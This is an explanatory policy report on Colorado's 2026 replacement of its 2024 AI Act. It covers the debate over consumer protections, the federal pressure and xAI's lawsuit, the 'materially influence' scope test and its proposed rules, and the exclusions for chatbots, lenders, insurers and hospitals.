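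Jed Brown, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, expected more complaints than the attorney general's office could handle. He asked for a private right of action, which business leaders had fought hard to keep out of the bill. People can already sue for discrimination under older laws. Brown's change would also have let them sue over the new duties, for example if an employer never told them about a system or refused to review the system's decision. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) also criticized the lack of such a right and the number of industries that the bill exempts.

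The Women's Foundation of Colorado, which also asked for amendments, later published an assessment by its policy intern, Aspen Rawson. In *Women Rising*, Rawson (2026) acknowledged the protections that remained but called the law "a retreat from the stronger promise of the 2024 law". Rawson was more positive about House Bill 26-1210, which limits the use of intimate personal data in algorithms that set individual prices and wages.

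### Lawmakers who voted yes with reservations

Only Republicans voted against the bill, the Miami Herald reported, so even the Democrats who wanted stronger rules voted for it. Representative Javier Mabrey of Denver said that "some regulation is better than none", but that the bill did "nowhere near enough" to protect people from systems that decide who gets a job or a home, according to The Colorado Sun. He wanted consumers to be able to sue, and he promised to bring the issue back in 2027.

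Mabrey also thought the debate had paid too much attention to keeping Colorado competitive. He said the industry seemed more interested in helping employers cut jobs than in creating them. He told the House that politicians across the country avoid regulating AI because they fear that technology donors will campaign against them, and that few issues have a wider gap between what voters want and what politicians do. In a Quinnipiac University poll in March, 74% of respondents said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. That gives his claim about voters some support, but it does not show that they wanted the particular changes he did.

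The sponsors had reservations too. Rodriguez told the Senate committee that the bill was "whittled down to no testing, no requirements", according to Colorado Newsline's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026). This understates the bill, which does impose some duties. Representative Jennifer Bacon said that anyone who had worked on the bill would agree it did not go far enough. She called it a "hop" in the right direction rather than a leap, and said that legislators still needed to discuss the privacy of the data fed into these systems.

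### The burden on the person who was rejected

At the signing, Senate President James Coleman, another sponsor, said he had applied for a job under the name Rashad and heard nothing. Two weeks later, he said, he applied for the same job under the name James and got it (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

Coleman did not say that software had rejected him, but his story illustrates the main objection to the law he was celebrating. He discovered the problem only because he applied twice. If a computer had screened his first application, the new law would have entitled him to a notice that it had played a part. He would have had nothing to correct, because the name Rashad was accurate. He could have requested a human review, but he would have had no particular reason to suspect that his name was the problem.

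The difficulty is greater when a system disadvantages a group only on average. Suppose 100 Black renters and 100 white renters, all equally likely to pay, apply to a landlord, and a scoring system leads the landlord to reject 40 of the Black renters and 25 of the white renters. All 65 get the same kind of notice. At the white rejection rate, the landlord would have accepted 15 more Black renters, but none of the 40 can tell whether she is among those 15. Like Ana, she cannot see how the system scored anyone else. If she sues with only her own rejection as evidence, a court may dismiss the case before she can demand the landlord's records.

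Under the 2024 Act, the landlord itself would have had to look for this difference. Travis Hall, a state director at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told the Miami Herald that the new bill "puts it more on the individual". He still considered the bill a starting point. He compared the 2024 rules to walking and the new ones to going "back a little bit to a crawl", but said Colorado was still moving forward.

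The groups that accepted the draft replied partly by defending the agreement behind it. Adam Fox of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, who had served on the working group, told senators that all sides had made concessions and that changes departing from the group's text "may disrupt the balance". Businesses could have withdrawn their support over an amendment to add audits or lawsuits, with eight days left in the session. This is a strong argument about what could pass in May 2026, but it does not address the objection that the law leaves people to find discrimination for themselves.

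Rodriguez had wanted developers to test their algorithms for discrimination. His more direct answer, in The Sum & Substance's *Rodriguez introduces new AI bill, drawing kudos from business and consumer groups* (2026), was that liability would still encourage them to prevent harm before selling a product. Kjersten Forseth, speaking for PART, also welcomed a "path to hold developers accountable" for discrimination. A developer that expects to pay for a biased product has a reason to test it, but that reason is weaker when the bias is unlikely to be discovered, and the rejected renters in the example would struggle to discover it.

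The notices could help with discovery if people pool them. A renter who does not know that a landlord uses software has no reason to ask about it. With notices, 40 renters could ask for the vendor's name and take their cases to an advocacy group, which might spot a repeated error, such as eviction cases attached to the wrong person. The group would have more trouble proving that Black and white renters fared differently, because it would also need to know whom the landlord accepted, and the landlord has to explain its decisions only to the people it turned down.

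## The case against state AI rules and the federal pressure on Colorado

Business and advocacy groups in Colorado argued over how strict the state's rules should be. President Donald Trump's administration thought states should mostly leave AI alone. In December 2025, three months before the working group finished its draft, Trump told federal agencies to act against state AI laws. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado in April 2026, about three weeks after the draft came out, and the Justice Department joined the suit.

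### The argument for a single national standard

Trump made three objections to state AI laws in Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that fifty states could produce fifty sets of rules, which would be especially hard on start-ups. He also wrote that state laws increasingly make companies build ideological bias into their models, and gave Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination as his example. His third objection was that some states regulate beyond their borders and so interfere with interstate commerce.

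Opponents of state AI rules argue that complying with different rules in each state costs small companies much more per customer. Suppose ten states each require a yearly assessment of the same hiring tool, with different definitions and forms. The seller has to write ten assessments whether it has 20 customers or 20,000. Polis made the same point about a "patchwork" of state rules when he signed the 2024 Act.

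The cost of complying with different states' AI rules depends on how much the rules differ. The 2024 Act accepted a similar enough impact assessment done for another law, which would have spared companies some duplicate work. Companies already deal with state differences in insurance, employment and consumer law.

A bigger weakness is that Congress has not passed a national standard to replace the state rules. If a court or Congress had blocked the 2024 Act without replacing it, Ana's landlord would have had no duty to tell her about its scoring system or check it for bias. She would have had only the older laws on discrimination and credit reports.

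People who want a national standard also disagree about what it should allow. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump, wants a federal framework to separate protections such as child safety and transparency from "Colorado-style ideological mandates". Much of the 2026 Act could pass that test, because it mainly requires notices and documentation. Trump's order is stricter, because it also targets laws that compel companies to make disclosures that violate the First Amendment.

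### Whether the 2024 Act made systems give false results

Trump wrote that Colorado's law "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid treating or affecting protected groups differently. By April 2026, the Justice Department was making the claim more firmly. Brett Shumate, head of its Civil Division, said that laws like Colorado's do force models to produce false results (Justice Department, 2026).

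The 2024 Act did not require companies to make a system's output less accurate. Its duty of care covered only discrimination that was already unlawful. In Obermeyer's hospital example, reducing the bias would have made the scores a better measure of illness.

The case is harder when accurate scores still produce unequal results. Suppose a lender's model correctly predicts that 10% of one racial group and 15% of another will default. If the lender rejects everyone above a certain level of risk, it will probably reject a larger share of the second group. It could even out the results by lowering that group's risk scores, but the new scores would be false.

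The Act would not normally have required this. Changing people's scores because of their race is itself differential treatment, which discrimination law generally forbids in lending. Discrimination law also often lets a business defend an unequal result by showing that it needs the practice and has no less discriminatory alternative. An accurate credit score could therefore be lawful despite the gap, in which case it would not count as algorithmic discrimination.

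The Justice Department made a more careful version of the argument in court. According to the Clearinghouse's case summary of *xAI v. Weiser*, the department argued that deployers had to assess and correct the risk of unlawful discrimination before any court had found discrimination. A cautious company might then adjust its system for race or sex to remove every disparity, lawful or not.

This argument is plausible, because a company often can't tell in advance what a court would call unlawful. But that would be pressure on companies, not an order to falsify anything. Existing discrimination law creates some of the same pressure, and the 2026 Act leaves that law in place.

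### What the executive order can do

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. Congress can preempt a state law by passing a statute, and a federal agency can sometimes do it with a regulation if Congress has given it the power. A president's instructions to his agencies do not preempt state law. The law firm Taft noted in *Executive Order 14365* that the order does not overturn any existing or proposed state AI law.

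A federal court can also strike down a state law that violates the Constitution, even if Congress has passed nothing on the subject. Trump's order directs agencies to try all of these routes, and to use federal money as well:

| Instrument | What the order directs | What it can do to a state law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Litigation Task Force | The Justice Department challenges state AI laws in court | A judge can block the law, but only on a legal ground |
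| List of "onerous" laws | The Commerce Department names state laws that conflict with federal policy | Nothing directly, but the list guides lawsuits and funding |
| Broadband money | Commerce denies the listed states some of their remaining funds from a federal broadband program | The law stays in force but costs the state money |
| Other grants | Agencies consider whether they can attach conditions about state AI laws | A state may have to promise not to enforce its law while it receives the grant |
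| Disclosure standard | The Federal Communications Commission considers a national reporting rule for AI models | The rule could override state rules if Congress gave the commission that power |
| Policy statement | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains when its ban on deception overrides state laws | Courts can disagree with the FTC's reading |
| Proposed statute | White House advisers write a recommendation for Congress | Nothing unless Congress passes it |

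The grant conditions could stop enforcement of state AI laws without a court ruling or an act of Congress. A state that needed the money might agree not to enforce its law, which would stay on the books with no effect. But the broadband condition applies only as far as federal law allows, and states can sue over conditions that Congress did not authorize.

The FTC's role depends on the argument about false results. The theory is that changing a model's truthful output to comply with a state law deceives consumers, so the state law conflicts with the federal ban on deception. The theory would not apply to a law that doesn't require such changes.

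Trump also barred his advisers from recommending that the proposed statute preempt otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most data center matters, or how state governments buy and use AI. If the statute kept those limits, Colorado could still regulate, for example, the systems its agencies use to make decisions about benefits.

The order gave Commerce and the FTC until March 11, 2026 to produce the list, the broadband conditions and the policy statement. That deadline fell six days before Polis announced the working group's agreement. The administration was still using Colorado as an example months later. In July, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) described a federal proposal that specifically mentioned Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state's legislature had already voted to repeal.

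### The attempts in Congress

A statute would settle the matter more firmly than the order, but Congress has repeatedly failed to pass one. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were again seeking support in November for language against enforcing those laws. Trump signed his order three weeks later. The White House followed it with a legislative framework on March 20, 2026, three days after Polis announced the March draft.

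Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the next proposal on June 4, a draft that would preempt some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also write existing federal AI programs into law, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

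The draft House bill would affect Colorado less than headlines about it suggest. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that the bill would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", and would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. Colorado could probably still require landlords to send notices to rejected renters, because those notices concern the use of an AI system. The state's rules for developers would be more likely to be blocked. A court might decide that requiring a vendor to describe its training data targets development, or that the requirement only regulates what the vendor tells its customers.

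By September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). More of them were willing to regulate AI than before, but McDaniel (2026) did not expect quick results (*Congress is under pressure to act on AI*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that Trump still opposed regulation. The only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections dealt with consumers' electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

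Democrats then won control of both chambers of Congress, starting in January 2027. Any preemption bill that does not pass before then will lapse, and its supporters will have to start again. In December, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicted that the patchwork of state laws would survive the elections, though the new Congress might still set a federal standard. Colorado had no federal AI statute to fit its rules around when it wrote the 2026 Act, and there is still none.

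### xAI's lawsuit

xAI filed its suit in the federal district court in Denver on April 9, 2026. The company is based in California and has no offices in Colorado, but it has customers there for its language model, Grok. It said the 2024 Act would treat Grok as a high-risk system because customers can use it in consequential decisions, such as when an employer has it screen résumés.

In xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company argued that the Act violated the Constitution in six ways:

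- It made xAI change what Grok says to match Colorado's views, contrary to the First Amendment.
- It made xAI publish statements about bias that the company would not otherwise make, also contrary to the First Amendment.
- It regulated business that takes place entirely outside Colorado.
- It burdened interstate commerce far more than it benefited Colorado.
- Its key terms were too vague for a company to know what it had to do.
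- It denied equal protection by forbidding some discrimination while allowing programs to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

The first claim rests on the idea that Grok's answers are xAI's own speech, because the company chooses the training data and writes the instructions that shape them. This argument is more convincing for a political essay than for a score an employer uses to reject an applicant. Apart from its requirement to tell people they were dealing with AI, the Act covered Grok only when it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one.

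The claim about disclosures is stronger. Courts are more lenient when a state requires a business to publish uncontroversial facts, such as calorie counts. xAI argued that a statement about a model's risk of discrimination is different, because researchers disagree about what counts as bias and how to measure it. It suggested that Colorado could test the models itself and publish the results. That might work for Grok, which anyone can use, but it would be harder for a tenant-screening system that the vendor offers only to landlords.

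To show how far the Act reached, xAI imagined a health care company outside Colorado that uses Grok in a medical decision about a visiting Colorado resident. The example exposes a real problem with the Act's wording, which protected Colorado residents without expressly requiring the decision to take place in the state. But the Supreme Court held in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) that a state law is not automatically invalid just because it affects business elsewhere, so xAI had to argue that Colorado was directly regulating out-of-state transactions.

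xAI also overstated its own exposure. It said that it could be liable no matter how unforeseeable the discrimination was, but the duty it quoted earlier in the same complaint covers only "known or reasonably foreseeable" risks. Nor did a developer have to guard against uses that it had not intended and contracted for.

On April 24, the Justice Department asked to join the case over the equal protection claim. This was the first time it had intervened in a challenge to state AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that the Act was unconstitutional because it required companies to prevent unintended disparities by race and sex while exempting some discrimination in favor of diversity. The exception allowed businesses to run diversity programs but did not require them to.

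Chief Judge Daniel Domenico allowed the department to join the case the same day. Weiser did not oppose the request, but his opposition would probably have made little difference, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the United States an unconditional right to join an equal protection case once the U.S. attorney general certifies that the case is of general public importance.

### What the court ordered on April 27

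News reports and lawyers described the next step differently. NTD's *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado’s New AI Law* (2026) reported that a federal judge had blocked the state from enforcing the Act. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) described a pause that the parties had requested. Law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* described an agreement not to enforce the Act against xAI.

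The docket supports Bloomberg Government's account. xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser jointly asked the court to suspend the case and temporarily stop enforcement. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the request three days later. He wrote that a stay would save the parties the cost of litigating, would not harm xAI, and was in the public interest. He did not rule on any of the constitutional claims. xAI had not yet filed a motion for a preliminary injunction, which would have required a judge to consider whether those claims were likely to succeed.

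The law is "blocked" in that Weiser's promise not to enforce it became a court order, which he can't drop at will, but the word wrongly suggests that the judge found fault with the law. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado barred enforcement against anyone, not just xAI, under the 2024 Act or its replacement.

### Where the case stands after the repeal

Between the April order and November 16, 2026, the only new matter on the case's docket was a lawyer's withdrawal in early October. The Clearinghouse lists the case as ongoing, with no winner and no relief granted.

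xAI is waiting for Colorado's rules on the 2026 Act, because its 28 days to ask for a preliminary injunction start only when Weiser adopts them. The rules were still proposals when his office held its formal hearing on October 26, a date reported by Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. Business groups asked him that day to revise them, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. If Weiser adopts the rules in the last days of December, xAI's motion will be due in late January.

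xAI will have to rewrite much of its case if it wants to challenge the new law. The April order directs it to amend its complaint "if necessary". The 2026 Act dropped the duty of care against algorithmic discrimination, which was the main target of the equal protection claim and of the claim that Colorado was changing Grok's speech. Without an equal protection claim, the Justice Department would also lose its ground for entering the case.

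xAI could still object to forced disclosures, because developers would still have to document their systems. But a list of intended uses and categories of training data is more factual than an assessment of bias, so Colorado should find the requirement easier to defend. xAI could also call new terms such as "materially influence" vague, or it could decide that the rewrite gives it enough and drop the suit.

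A federal judge refused xAI a preliminary injunction on September 4 in a similar dispute over Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of people. The judge did so mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law was signed to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed. The ruling is weak evidence of how xAI will do in Colorado, because the judge did not discuss the merits of the free speech claim, and the Colorado court itself set the timetable.

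### How much federal pressure explains the rewrite

In June 2024, seven months before Trump's second inauguration, Colorado's leaders promised to revise the 2024 Act. By August 2025, Rodriguez had offered to give up both the duty of reasonable care and impact assessments. Trump didn't sign his order until that December, so the rewrite's main concessions can't have originated with it.

The lawsuit came too late to shape the March draft, and the bill that followed kept most of the draft's text. xAI relied on state officials' own doubts about the law, quoting Polis's reservations from 2024 and Weiser's remark in August 2025 that it was "really problematic" and needed fixing.

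Weiser probably agreed to the pause because he did not want to spend months defending a law that he disliked and that the legislature was about to replace. He was hardly reluctant to fight the administration, having filed or joined 80 lawsuits against it by September 2026, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Defending Colorado*.

Federal pressure could still have affected the bargaining. Three attempts to rewrite the law had failed by the end of August 2025, and the fourth succeeded in the months after the order. Colorado General Assembly staff told legislators in *The Federal Regulatory Landscape for Artificial Intelligence* that the order singles out Colorado, and described a webinar on its implications that the National Conference of State Legislatures held in January 2026. If the talks failed, business groups could wait for the federal government to weaken the law. The pause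 in enforcement also gave consumer groups less reason to hold out.

The professional facilitator, the exclusion of legislators from the talks and the June 30 deadline could also explain the success in 2026. The working group met in private, so outsiders can't tell how much it discussed the order.

Federal pressure probably made a deal easier to reach and weakened the advocates' position near the end, without determining the deal's terms. As of December 2026, the rewrite had not ended Colorado's conflict with the federal government. The Justice Department was still a party to the lawsuit, and the order suspending enforcement also covered the new law.

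## Which decisions and organizations the rules should reach

Industry wanted Colorado's law to exempt decisions that a person reviews, while consumer groups wanted to keep its scope broad. The March draft gave each side part of what it wanted. It raised how much a system must influence a decision before the law applies, and it excluded several kinds of software, decisions and organizations, but it did not exempt every decision that a person reviews.

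### From "substantial factor" to "materially influence"

Under the 2024 Act, an AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in making a decision and was capable of altering the outcome. The Colorado AI Policy Work Group's proposal replaced this with a two-part test. An output "materially influences" a decision if it is a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor and affects the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying, or otherwise meaningfully altering" how someone makes the decision. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count. The 2026 Act has almost the same wording.

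The proposal would replace a test based on what an output could do with one based on what it did.

Suppose an employer receives 400 applications, software ranks them, and a recruiter reads only the top 40. Both the 2024 Act and the 2026 proposal would cover the software, because it kept 360 people from being considered. If the recruiter instead reads all 400 in ranked order, the 2024 Act would still apply, since an applicant's rank could sway her. The proposal's text could be read either way. The employer could argue that the order changed nobody's result, and the state could reply that the definition includes "ranking" and extends to changes in how someone makes a decision, which a ranked list surely causes.

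The 2024 Act would have covered an AI-generated summary of a case file if a benefits caseworker relied on it. The March draft excludes tools used solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. This makes sense for software that sorts documents by date, but a summary that omits a key fact can change the outcome of a case. If a language model condenses a 60-page file to one page and leaves out the hospital stay that made someone miss a deadline, a caseworker who reads only the summary will probably cut off the person's benefits.

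The exclusion also seems to contain a drafting error. Both the draft and the Act refer to "human review of administrative processing". Davis Polk summarizes the phrase as human review "or" administrative processing, which is probably what the drafters meant. Read literally, the exclusion would cover very few summaries.

A loan officer sees that an applicant scored 38 out of 100, rejects him, and says she relied on his income and debts instead. Under the 2024 Act, the lender could have argued that a score she ignored did not assist her, but would have had trouble explaining why she had it in front of her. Under the proposal's new test, the law does not apply if she is telling the truth. But nobody else can check, and she may not know how much the score affected her.

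The new test is also harder to apply in advance. The 2026 Act requires a business to give notice before it uses a covered system, but whether a score affects the outcome depends on what the loan officer does after seeing it. A cautious lender will give everyone the notice, but others can wait and argue in each case that the score didn't affect the decision.

The rewrite narrowed the scope in some respects but widened it in two others. Davis Polk points out that a decision now has to "relate to" someone's access to a job, home or service, whereas the 2024 Act required a material legal or similarly significant effect. The definition of the technology is also wider. The 2024 Act covered AI systems, which infer from their inputs how to produce an output. The March draft and the 2026 Act cover any technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce output for a decision about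 someone, so a simple program that rejects every applicant below a fixed income can qualify.

### How the attorney general proposes to read the test

The 2026 Act allows the attorney general to clarify "materially influence" with presumptions, examples and objective indicators. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published on August 11, asked the public to choose between two definitions of a de minimis factor:

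- The broad standard would ignore an output only if its impact on the outcome was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". An output could count even if other factors mattered more.
- The narrow standard would ignore an output if it was "not a substantial factor". An output could fall below this line if other, independent factors played a "significantly larger role".

(The names are descriptive. The department calls them Standard 1 and Standard 2.)

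Suppose a lender awards up to 50 points for income, 30 for existing debts and 20 for an automated score, and requires 70 to approve a loan. An applicant gets 45, 22 and 2, for a total of 69. The automated score had the least weight, but one more point from it would have secured the loan. The score clearly counts under the broad standard. Under the narrow one, the lender could argue that income and debts played a significantly larger role, although the state could answer that a factor capable of changing the outcome was substantial.

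The broad standard fits the ordinary meaning of "de minimis" better. The legislature was replacing a law that used the words "substantial factor", and it chose different words. The Act separately excludes trivial uses, so "de minimis" would add little if it meant only "trivial". This is the best textual argument for the narrow standard, but statutes are often redundant, and the overlap is a weak reason to read "more than trivial" as "substantial".

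Both versions came with the same presumption. The department would presume that an output materially influenced a decision if it set a threshold, limited the options, or produced a rank, score, recommendation or similar inference, and if the output:

- was about the person concerned
- was seen by the decision-maker before or during the decision, or used to screen the information she saw
- was consistent with the outcome

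The loan officer's score meets these conditions, so the lender would have to rebut the presumption. Under the broad standard, it could do so by showing that she recorded her judgment before seeing the score, or that a documented and consistently applied rule, such as a minimum grade average, determined the outcome. Her word alone would probably not be enough. Under the narrow standard, the lender could point out that she analyzed other substantial information, that this information supported a rejection, and that she had the knowledge and authority to decide for herself. A competent officer with a full file could usually show all of that, even if the score had swayed her.

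Under the presumption, the employer using the résumé ranker also could not claim independent review of the 360 applications that nobody opened. For the recruiter who read all 400, the result would depend on the standard. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, warned in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* that the choice of standard would determine whether the law covered some of the most common recruiting tools at all.

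The Act's exclusion for summaries stops applying when a system produces an inference that materially influences the decision. For its presumption, the department defined an inference to include any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion". If that definition also applied to the exclusion, a summary that called an applicant "unreliable" could bring the tool under the law, but one that left out the hospital stay might not.

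Business groups preferred the narrow standard. SIFMA (2026), which represents the securities industry, wanted it strengthened further. It asked the department to recognize that a system does not materially influence a decision when it only selects cases for a person to review. That is reasonable if the reviewer considers each case afresh, but less so if she knows that the software approved all the other cases and sent her only the doubtful ones.

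Crenshaw, who wrote the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's comments, said the department adopted the narrow standard in its revised draft of October 6. He supported that choice and the new list of ways to rebut the presumption, which includes hard cut-offs, independent review and other evidence from the time of the decision. But he objected that the presumption still applied whenever an output matched the outcome. He argued that this confuses correlation with causation and "penalizes accuracy", because a good tool and a good reviewer will often agree.

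Crenshaw is right that agreement proves little. If a tool and a loan officer are each correct 90% of the time and err independently, they will agree on 82% of applications even if the tool has no effect on the officer. But the presumption only determines who has to produce evidence, and the lender has the officer's notes. Instead of asking whether the two decisions match, Crenshaw would test whether the reviewer had the authority, knowledge and information to decide independently, but a reviewer could have all three and still follow the score.

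He also asked the department to confirm that the Act does not cover tools that apply fixed, human-written criteria, arguing that they exercise no discretion. The Act's coverage does not depend on whether a tool exercises discretion, so this would be a new exclusion rather than a clarification.

The privacy group EPIC wanted stricter rules. In July, EPIC (2026) and two allied groups urged the department to close "some of the loopholes in the legislative text". EPIC called the proposed rules a positive step after the October hearing, but its counsel, Kara Williams, testified that "many of the draft rules will allow deployers to continue to avoid responsibility". The narrow standard is open to that criticism, because a company could escape the law by documenting that its reviewers were qualified, without showing that they disagreed with the software when they should have.

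Weiser had apparently not issued final rules by early December 2026, so the standard could still change.

### California's higher threshold

California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on January 1, 2027, and many companies will have to follow both states' rules. California covers a system only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan explains that a business avoids this threshold if a human reviewer:

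- knows how to interpret and use the output
- reviews and analyzes the output and any other relevant information
- has authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

California's rules would not cover a loan decision if a trained loan officer studied the applicant's finances, even if she admitted that the score had influenced her. Nor would they cover a hiring decision if the recruiter properly analyzed all 400 applications. If she finished them in an hour, at nine seconds each, the employer would have trouble arguing that she had analyzed them. The summarizing tool would probably fall outside the rules too, unless the caseworker simply approved all its suggestions.

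CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, called Colorado's threshold "significantly lower" than California's and asked for rules that tighten it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce made a similar complaint in September, comparing Colorado's definitions with those of California, Connecticut and the EU's privacy law. The October draft brings Colorado's approach considerably closer to California's, because the narrow standard also depends on the reviewer's knowledge, authority and use of other information. The remaining difference is that in Colorado these facts are evidence against a presumption, while in California they put the system outside the rules by definition.

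Colorado also covers more organizations. California's rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue or the personal information of 100,000 consumers or households. Colorado sets no minimum size and includes nonprofits. It also covers insurance, government benefits, and some decisions about price and terms, whereas California covers only decisions to provide or deny a service. If Ana's landlord had accepted her but charged a much larger deposit because of her score, she could have had rights under Colorado's law but probably not under rules like California's.

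### Decisions and software left out

The March draft dropped only one of the 2024 Act's eight areas, legal services, and the legislature did not restore it. A private legal aid group could use software to choose which tenants to defend against eviction without telling those it turned away.

For employment, the 2026 Act covers work that "creates or may create an employer-employee relationship", and the draft relied on Colorado's existing definitions of employer and employee. A delivery company is therefore probably not covered when it uses an algorithm to drop drivers it treats as independent contractors, although those drivers lose their income much as employees would.

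Both texts exclude advertising, marketing, product recommendations, search and content moderation. An advertising system that shows engineering jobs mainly to men can affect who gets hired, but a woman who never sees the advertisement has not been rejected for the job, so it is hard to see how she would receive a notice of an adverse outcome. The word "search" is undefined. A vendor might call its résumé ranker a candidate search engine because a recruiter types in a description and receives a ranked list. The attorney general could answer that the ranking determines whom the employer considers, whatever the product is called.

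The March draft and the 2026 Act treat everyday software differently from the 2024 Act, which exempted a list of ordinary technologies unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. The 2026 Act excludes 14 kinds of technology, including calculators, databases, firewalls and spell-checkers, without that condition. Only spreadsheets must require human analysis and avoid machine learning to be excluded. In the March draft, this limit followed the words "databases, and spreadsheets", so it arguably applied to both. The Act's clearer list seems to remove the limit for databases. A tenant-screening company could try to describe its product as a database, although a court would probably care more about the scores it produces.

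The proposal broadly excludes fraud prevention, which resolves the bankers' complaint about Rodriguez's spring 2025 bill. If a bank's software flags an account as fraudulent, the bank can close it without following the notice and review rules. The bank then doesn't have to explain its methods to criminals, but an innocent customer also has no right to notice or review.

The March draft limited the exclusion for facial recognition to tools whose sole purpose was to confirm that people are who they claim to be. In the Act, this limit applies only to tools for complying with economic sanctions. The draft would have covered a lender that compared applicants' faces with a gallery of suspected fraudsters, but that lender could now claim the fraud exclusion.

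### The exclusion for general chatbots

A general chatbot such as Grok can answer trivia questions or rank job applicants, depending on what its user types. The March draft excludes chatbots and similar tools that give people information, recommendations or other content, as long as:

- the tool is not contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended for use in consequential decisions
- an acceptable use policy prohibits using its content in such decisions

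This is a sensible way to avoid regulating a chatbot company for uses it has tried to prevent. xAI, for instance, could adopt a policy against using Grok to screen résumés and stop selling it for that purpose. It would lose some customers but have fewer legal duties.

A chatbot company's policy against screening job applicants could also exempt employers who ignore it, leaving applicants unprotected. Suppose a manager pastes 50 résumés into the chatbot, asks for the best five and interviews only those. If the policy means the chatbot does not count as automated decision-making technology, then the employer is not using any either, and has no duties under the proposal to the other 45 applicants.

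The 2026 Act weakens this argument because its exclusion requires that the tool not be intended "by a person" for use in a consequential decision. The employer is legally a person and intended that use, so the exclusion should not apply. The draft did not specify whose intention mattered, so it could be read to mean only the chatbot company's. That company would still owe no documents under the Act, because a developer owes them for a use only if it marketed, configured, sold or licensed the system for that use.

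The Act also limits the exclusion to technology that communicates "with consumers", so a tool built solely for hiring managers may not qualify. An employer could still exploit the exclusion by saying that a manager acted on his own and that the business never intended to use the chatbot. A chatbot company could exploit it by publishing a ban and never trying to enforce it, because the Act requires a policy but does not require anyone to check whether customers obey it. In either case, rejected applicants would be unlikely to find out.

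### Schools, lenders, insurers and hospitals

The working group postponed its final vote partly because members disagreed about whether to exempt hospitals and insurers completely. It came close to doing so, while keeping schools and lenders under the law with some adjustments:

| Organization | 2024 Act | March draft | 2026 Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schools | Covered | Covered, but can use existing student-record procedures | Same |
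| Lenders | Banks and credit unions exempt if examined under equally strict AI rules | Covered, but can combine state and federal notices | Covered; a federal notice is enough if it also contains what Colorado requires |
| Insurers | Compliant if subject to Colorado's insurance-algorithm statute | Same for insurance decisions; covered as employers | Same as the draft |
| Hospitals and other health care entities | Exempt for some recommendations that a clinician had to act on | Mostly exempt, except as employers | Mostly exempt, except as employers; providers must operate from within Colorado |

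Schools can rely on procedures under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, and the exclusions also cover classroom personalization and routine academic administration. Those procedures work well for a student whose school places her in the wrong program, because she already has a right to inspect her records. But the federal law generally gives rights to people who have attended the institution, so a rejected college applicant who never enrolled may not be able to use the procedures.

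Lenders gave up a possible exemption and got only simpler paperwork in return. In August, the Colorado Department of Law proposed defining financial and lending services as credit and loans, money transfers and exchanges, deposit and checking accounts, check cashing, and installment plans. The rules would therefore cover a bank that used a score to refuse someone a checking account, unless it was trying to prevent fraud.

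Insurers have a better claim to special treatment because a separate Colorado statute already prohibits unfair discrimination through outside data, algorithms and predictive models. That prohibition aims to prevent discrimination more directly than the 2026 Act does. The statute does not automatically give rejected customers the notice that the Act requires, but the Act allows the state's insurance commissioner to adopt rules on notices and disclosures.

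The Act is less clear about organizations that hire someone else to run their software. A staffing agency might rank 400 applicants and send an employer five names. The department asked in August which of the two should carry out the deployer's duties. Its draft defines "deploy" as using a system in a way that materially influences a consequential decision, which could describe both. Unless the final rules assign these duties, each could assume the other had sent the notices.

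The health care exemption is the widest. It covers any "covered entity" under the federal medical privacy law, which includes health insurers and most hospitals and doctors, as well as companies that provide services to them. They only have to give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies. If they use a system to decide who qualifies for financial assistance, they must also explain its role, the information they used, and how to ask for corrections or human review.

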